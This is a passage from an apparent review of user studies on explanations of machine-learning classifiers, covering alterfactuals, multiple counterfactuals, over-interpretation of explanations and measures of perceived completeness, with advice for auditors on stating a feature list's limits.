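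The people who saw concepts did worse than chance. About 81% of them called the background relevant, while only 46% called the legs relevant. They commonly complained that the highlighting covered the whole animal, so, as with heatmaps, they could not separate its legs from its colour or posture.

The result is stronger evidence against these five concepts than against concept methods in general. The concepts correlated only weakly with the logit (0.21 to 0.34). Because the network's activations included negative numbers, the team could not use non-negative factorisation, which tends to produce concepts that correspond to parts of an image.

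### Showing what can change without effect

People who wrongly suspected the background needed evidence that it made no difference. An alterfactual explanation is meant to supply this. It changes the irrelevant features of an input as much as possible while leaving the decision alone. For an input x, a model M and a decision boundary B, the alterfactual a maximises

d(x, a), subject to M(a) = M(x) and d(a, B) = d(x, B),

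where d is distance. The second condition keeps the altered input as far from a different decision as the original was.

Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022), in *Alterfactual Explanations*, tried the idea on 113 online workers with an imaginary AI that detects forged historical documents. Its hidden rule called a document forged if it had 50 words or fewer, or if it had 51 to 150 words on light or medium parchment. The year of creation never mattered. Participants saw explanations like these:

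| | Original | Alterfactual | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 40 | 40 | 51 |
| Parchment | dark | light | dark |
| Year | 150 BC | AD 200 | 150 BC |
| Decision | forged | forged | authentic |

This alterfactual is true of one document but could mislead someone about the AI as a whole, because parchment colour matters for documents of 51 to 150 words. It also breaks the second condition, because the original needs 11 more words to pass as authentic, while the altered version needs either 111 more words or 11 more words and darker parchment.

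People who saw alterfactuals judged the relevance of the three features better than people who saw counterfactuals, both kinds of explanation, or no explanation. They did better mainly on parchment colour, perhaps because they saw it vary freely for some documents and stay fixed for others. The alterfactual group was not significantly better at predicting the AI's decisions. The researchers suspect that seeing both kinds of explanation overwhelmed people.

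The evidence is weak. The researchers moved everyone who never opened an explanation into the group without explanations, so assignment to the groups was no longer random. Judging by the degrees of freedom in the satisfaction analysis, only 45 of the 113 participants appear to have remained in the three explanation groups combined.

Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024) ran a later experiment, reported in *Relevant Irrelevance*, with a real image classifier that distinguishes ankle boots from sneakers. They trained a generator with four penalties for images that looked unrealistic, changed the classifier's decision, stayed too similar to the original, or moved towards or away from an approximation of the decision boundary. They showed the generated images to 131 people recruited at a university.

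This time the pattern reversed. People who saw alterfactuals, alone or with counterfactuals, predicted the classifier's decisions better than people who saw only counterfactuals or no explanation. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they judged which features were relevant. Mertes and colleagues point out that even the group without explanations did well on that task, presumably because people already know that boots have shafts. The correct answers were also uncertain, since the researchers chose the "relevant" features based on their own experience with the classifier and on the attribution tools LIME and SHAP.

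Each experiment found a benefit that the other did not, so it is too early to count on either. Alterfactuals also have the problem of redundant cues. If either a beak or water is enough for the bird detector, an alterfactual for a heron in a pond could replace the pond with a lawn and make water look irrelevant. Mertes and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged distance to the decision boundary does not guarantee that only irrelevant features have changed.

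### One counterfactual or several

Bove and colleagues (2023) ran a laboratory study with 112 participants, using a loan scenario, to test whether several counterfactuals help more than one. Participants who explored several did better on tests of understanding, felt they understood more and were more satisfied, according to the summary in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026). This supports producing several counterfactuals for each input, as DISSECT and other methods do.

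In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues describe Bove's test as checking whether people recognised the information as a counterfactual. A person could pass such a test without knowing which features were missing, so it does not show that people can assemble the full list of features from the explanations.

Kölmel and colleagues asked whether people learn more when they control how the counterfactuals are made. In all three versions of their interface, the 64 non-expert participants could request new sets of counterfactuals as often as they liked. One version used fixed settings for generating these sets, and another varied the settings at random. In the third, participants chose the settings themselves and could give features more or less weight or exclude them.

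People with control excluded more features, but they understood the classifier no better and were no more satisfied. They also reported the most mental effort and frustration. People with fixed settings were the most likely to feel that they understood. Kölmel and colleagues had suspected that interactive explanations did well in some earlier studies because they contained more information, and their result is consistent with that. But with 64 people in three groups, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

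An auditor has a reason to exclude features one at a time, but a non-expert with the same controls may not know what to look for.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Xuan and colleagues studied whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. Their 200 participants, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning, saw explanations of a model that predicted a high or low risk of disease from seven health measurements. The model was a decision tree for half the participants and logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability, for the other half. The researchers chose simple models so that every explanation would be accurate and any misunderstanding would come from the reader.

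Everyone saw four kinds of explanation:

- a bar chart of each feature's overall importance;
- a decision surface, which plots how one person's prediction changes as two features vary;
- a counterfactual in words;
- the model itself, as an equation with its coefficients or as a tree.

Users marked two statements about each explanation as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation showed whether one statement was true or false, and the right answer for the other was always "cannot infer". For example, the bar chart shows how important glucose and body mass index are, but not whether raising them would raise or lower the predicted risk. The decision surface shows the effect of two features, but not whether they are the two most important of the seven.

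| Explanation | Correct about what it contained | Correct about what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are derived from the study's regression coefficients. Guessing at random among the three answers would be correct 33% of the time, so for every explanation except the counterfactual, people noticed the gap less often than they would have by guessing. They mostly gave a definite answer to a question that the explanation did not give them enough information to answer.

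Xuan and colleagues' study suggests that understanding an explanation gives little protection against over-reading it. People who scored higher on what the explanations contained were not significantly better at recognising what they left out. Xuan and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the explanations people understand most easily are also the ones they over-interpret most. The two best-understood explanations did have the lowest scores in the last column, but these were not significantly lower than the scores for the model itself, which was the hardest to understand. Only the counterfactual's scores clearly differ from the rest. The statements also varied between explanations, and some may have been harder.

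Participants were also confident in their mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence was 72 for statements they could settle and 67 for statements they could not. On the statements they could not settle, people who answered wrongly were more confident than people who answered correctly. This difference was significant for feature importance and for the model itself, but not for the other two explanations.

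None of the statements was about whether the model used a feature that the explanation didn't mention. The closest result concerns the decision surface, where people tended to assume that the two features shown were the most important. A reader who sees "beak" and "water" on an auditor's list could easily assume the same, but the study does not show how many would.

People also use explanations of single decisions to form a view of how a model behaves overall. Chromik and colleagues (2021) found this in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, which gave SHAP explanations of individual predictions to 40 participants in one study and 107 online workers in another. When the researchers examined participants' views of the model, participants' ratings of their own understanding fell. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works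 until they have to explain it. Asking "Do you understand the list?" is therefore a weak check for an auditor.

### How complete an explanation seems

Perceived completeness is how complete users believe an explanation to be. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. In one of the most widely used, Hoffman and colleagues' Explanation Satisfaction Scale (2018), people rate how far they agree that an explanation "seems complete". Separate items cover whether it is satisfying and has sufficient detail.

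Other studies use "completeness" for a different question. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) asked 206 people to rate 30 counterfactuals on eight scales. Their item for completeness was "The explanation is sufficient in explaining the outcome", which is closer to sufficiency. Its average rating was 3.38 out of 6, and averages for individual counterfactuals ranged from 1.78 to 5.33.

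One of the counterfactuals concerned a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education who works 20 hours a week and earns less than average. According to this explanation, she must get a bachelor's degree to earn more than average. A participant can judge whether that sounds sufficient, but can't tell from it whether the model also uses her working hours. The ratings therefore measure how sufficient an explanation seems, and one that omits half the model's features could score well.

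*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses the same ratings to see which qualities are associated with overall satisfaction. With the other ratings held constant, one extra point for completeness was associated with 0.17 extra points for satisfaction. The increase was 0.36 points for feasibility (that the suggested change is realistic) and also for trust (that the change would bring about the promised result).

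When the researchers left out feasibility and trust, the figure for completeness rose to 0.41, the highest among the remaining ratings. Those ratings still accounted for 58% of the variation in satisfaction, compared with 76% for the full set. The figure for completeness rose so much because people who found a counterfactual realistic and believable also tended to call it complete, consistent and fair. The team suggests that they were judging the explanation as a whole. A high completeness rating may therefore partly reflect that the person liked the explanation.

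People can also mistake length for completeness. Domnich and colleagues describe research by Zemla and colleagues in which people preferred explanations of everyday events that gave several causes to those that gave only one, even if the added causes were false. If readers treat lists of features the same way, adding features that failed the editing test would make a list less accurate but seem more complete.

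A computed score might avoid these problems, but it doesn't track what people perceive. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, gave each of 85 counterfactuals a completeness score,

(importance of the top five features that the counterfactual changes) / (importance of all top five features),

with importance measured by SHAP. If the five features had importances of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, a counterfactual that changed only the first would score 0.5. The researchers compared this and six other scores with ratings from 167 people.

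Across all 85, the completeness score had almost no correlation with the combined quality rating (between −0.1 and 0.1). For predictions about obesity, higher completeness scores went with higher numbers on several rating scales, while for heart disease no score was significantly related to any rating. Liedeker and colleagues take the obesity result to mean that people preferred fuller explanations. However, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 "definitely no" on their questionnaire, and the paper does not mention reversing the numbers before calculating the correlations. If the researchers did not reverse them, the result would mean that people preferred less complete explanations. In either case, a high completeness score does not guarantee that readers will find the explanation complete.

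### Short lists and complete ones

Kulesza and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, call an explanation sound if it describes a system accurately, and complete if it describes the whole system. They gave 17 people explanations of a music recommender that varied in soundness and completeness. Completeness helped participants understand how the recommender worked more than soundness did, and they found the fuller explanations worth the effort of reading. They found badly oversimplified explanations more demanding and trusted them less.

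This seems to conflict with the user study by Kavouras and colleagues, in which people preferred shorter sets of actions for refused applicants, but the two studies gave people different tasks. Someone trying to understand how a system behaves can be misled by what the explanation omits, whereas someone choosing how to get a loan approved needs only one option that works. Neither study tested a list of image features, and 17 participants are too few to settle how long such a list should be.

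Participants in Xuan's study rated the complete model harder to understand than the bar chart or the decision surface, and they learned no more from it than from a single counterfactual. Of the four explanations, they judged the counterfactual the least sufficiently detailed and noticed its gaps most often. An explanation that feels incomplete may prompt people to ask what is missing, although a comparison of four explanations cannot establish that.

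For an auditor, a reasonable compromise is to keep the full list and show the features with the largest effects first. The rest should remain visible, because a short list looks complete when nothing indicates that there are more features. None of these studies compared such a layout with a plain list.

### What to tell readers about the list's limits

The advice that follows from this work differs a great deal in how well researchers have tested it.

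| Advice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Show images changing, instead of highlighting regions | Tested by Sixt and colleagues, with far better results than for highlighted concepts |
| Show several counterfactuals for a decision | Tested by Bove and colleagues, with better understanding than from one |
| Warn readers that the classifier may use shortcuts | Tested by Adebayo and colleagues, where only warned readers who also saw TCAV results rejected faulty classifiers |
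| Show what can change without effect | Tested twice by Mertes and colleagues, with conflicting results |
| Let readers adjust the settings | Tested by Kölmel and colleagues, with no gain in understanding and more frustration |
| Put each feature's measured effect beside its pictures | Untested |
| State what the list leaves out | Untested |
| Add a second explanation that fills the gaps in the first | Largely untested; combining alterfactuals and counterfactuals helped in one study and not in the other |

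Xuan and colleagues doubt that stating an explanation's limits is enough, because an explanation omits too much to list in full and readers may not know how to apply what they are told. They suggest combining explanations that each supply information the others omit, such as a chart of overall feature importance and a counterfactual.

Their first objection is weaker for a list of features, because one sentence can state the most important limit, which is that the classifier may rely on features not listed. The auditor can make this concrete by separating features that had no measurable effect from those nobody tested. For the bird detector, a note beside the summary might read: "Changing the colour of the sky made no difference in our tests. We did not test camera noise, and the detector may rely on other features we did not find."

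The note should also say which features are shortcuts. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people judged a model to be fit for use even when they knew it was biased. A reader may correctly learn that the detector uses water but see nothing wrong with that, since many birds live near water.

An auditor can use the method of Xuan and colleagues to test the note's wording on a few people before publishing it. The auditor might ask whether the detector relies on camera noise and let people answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". If most people answer "no", they have assumed the list is complete, and the note needs rewriting.
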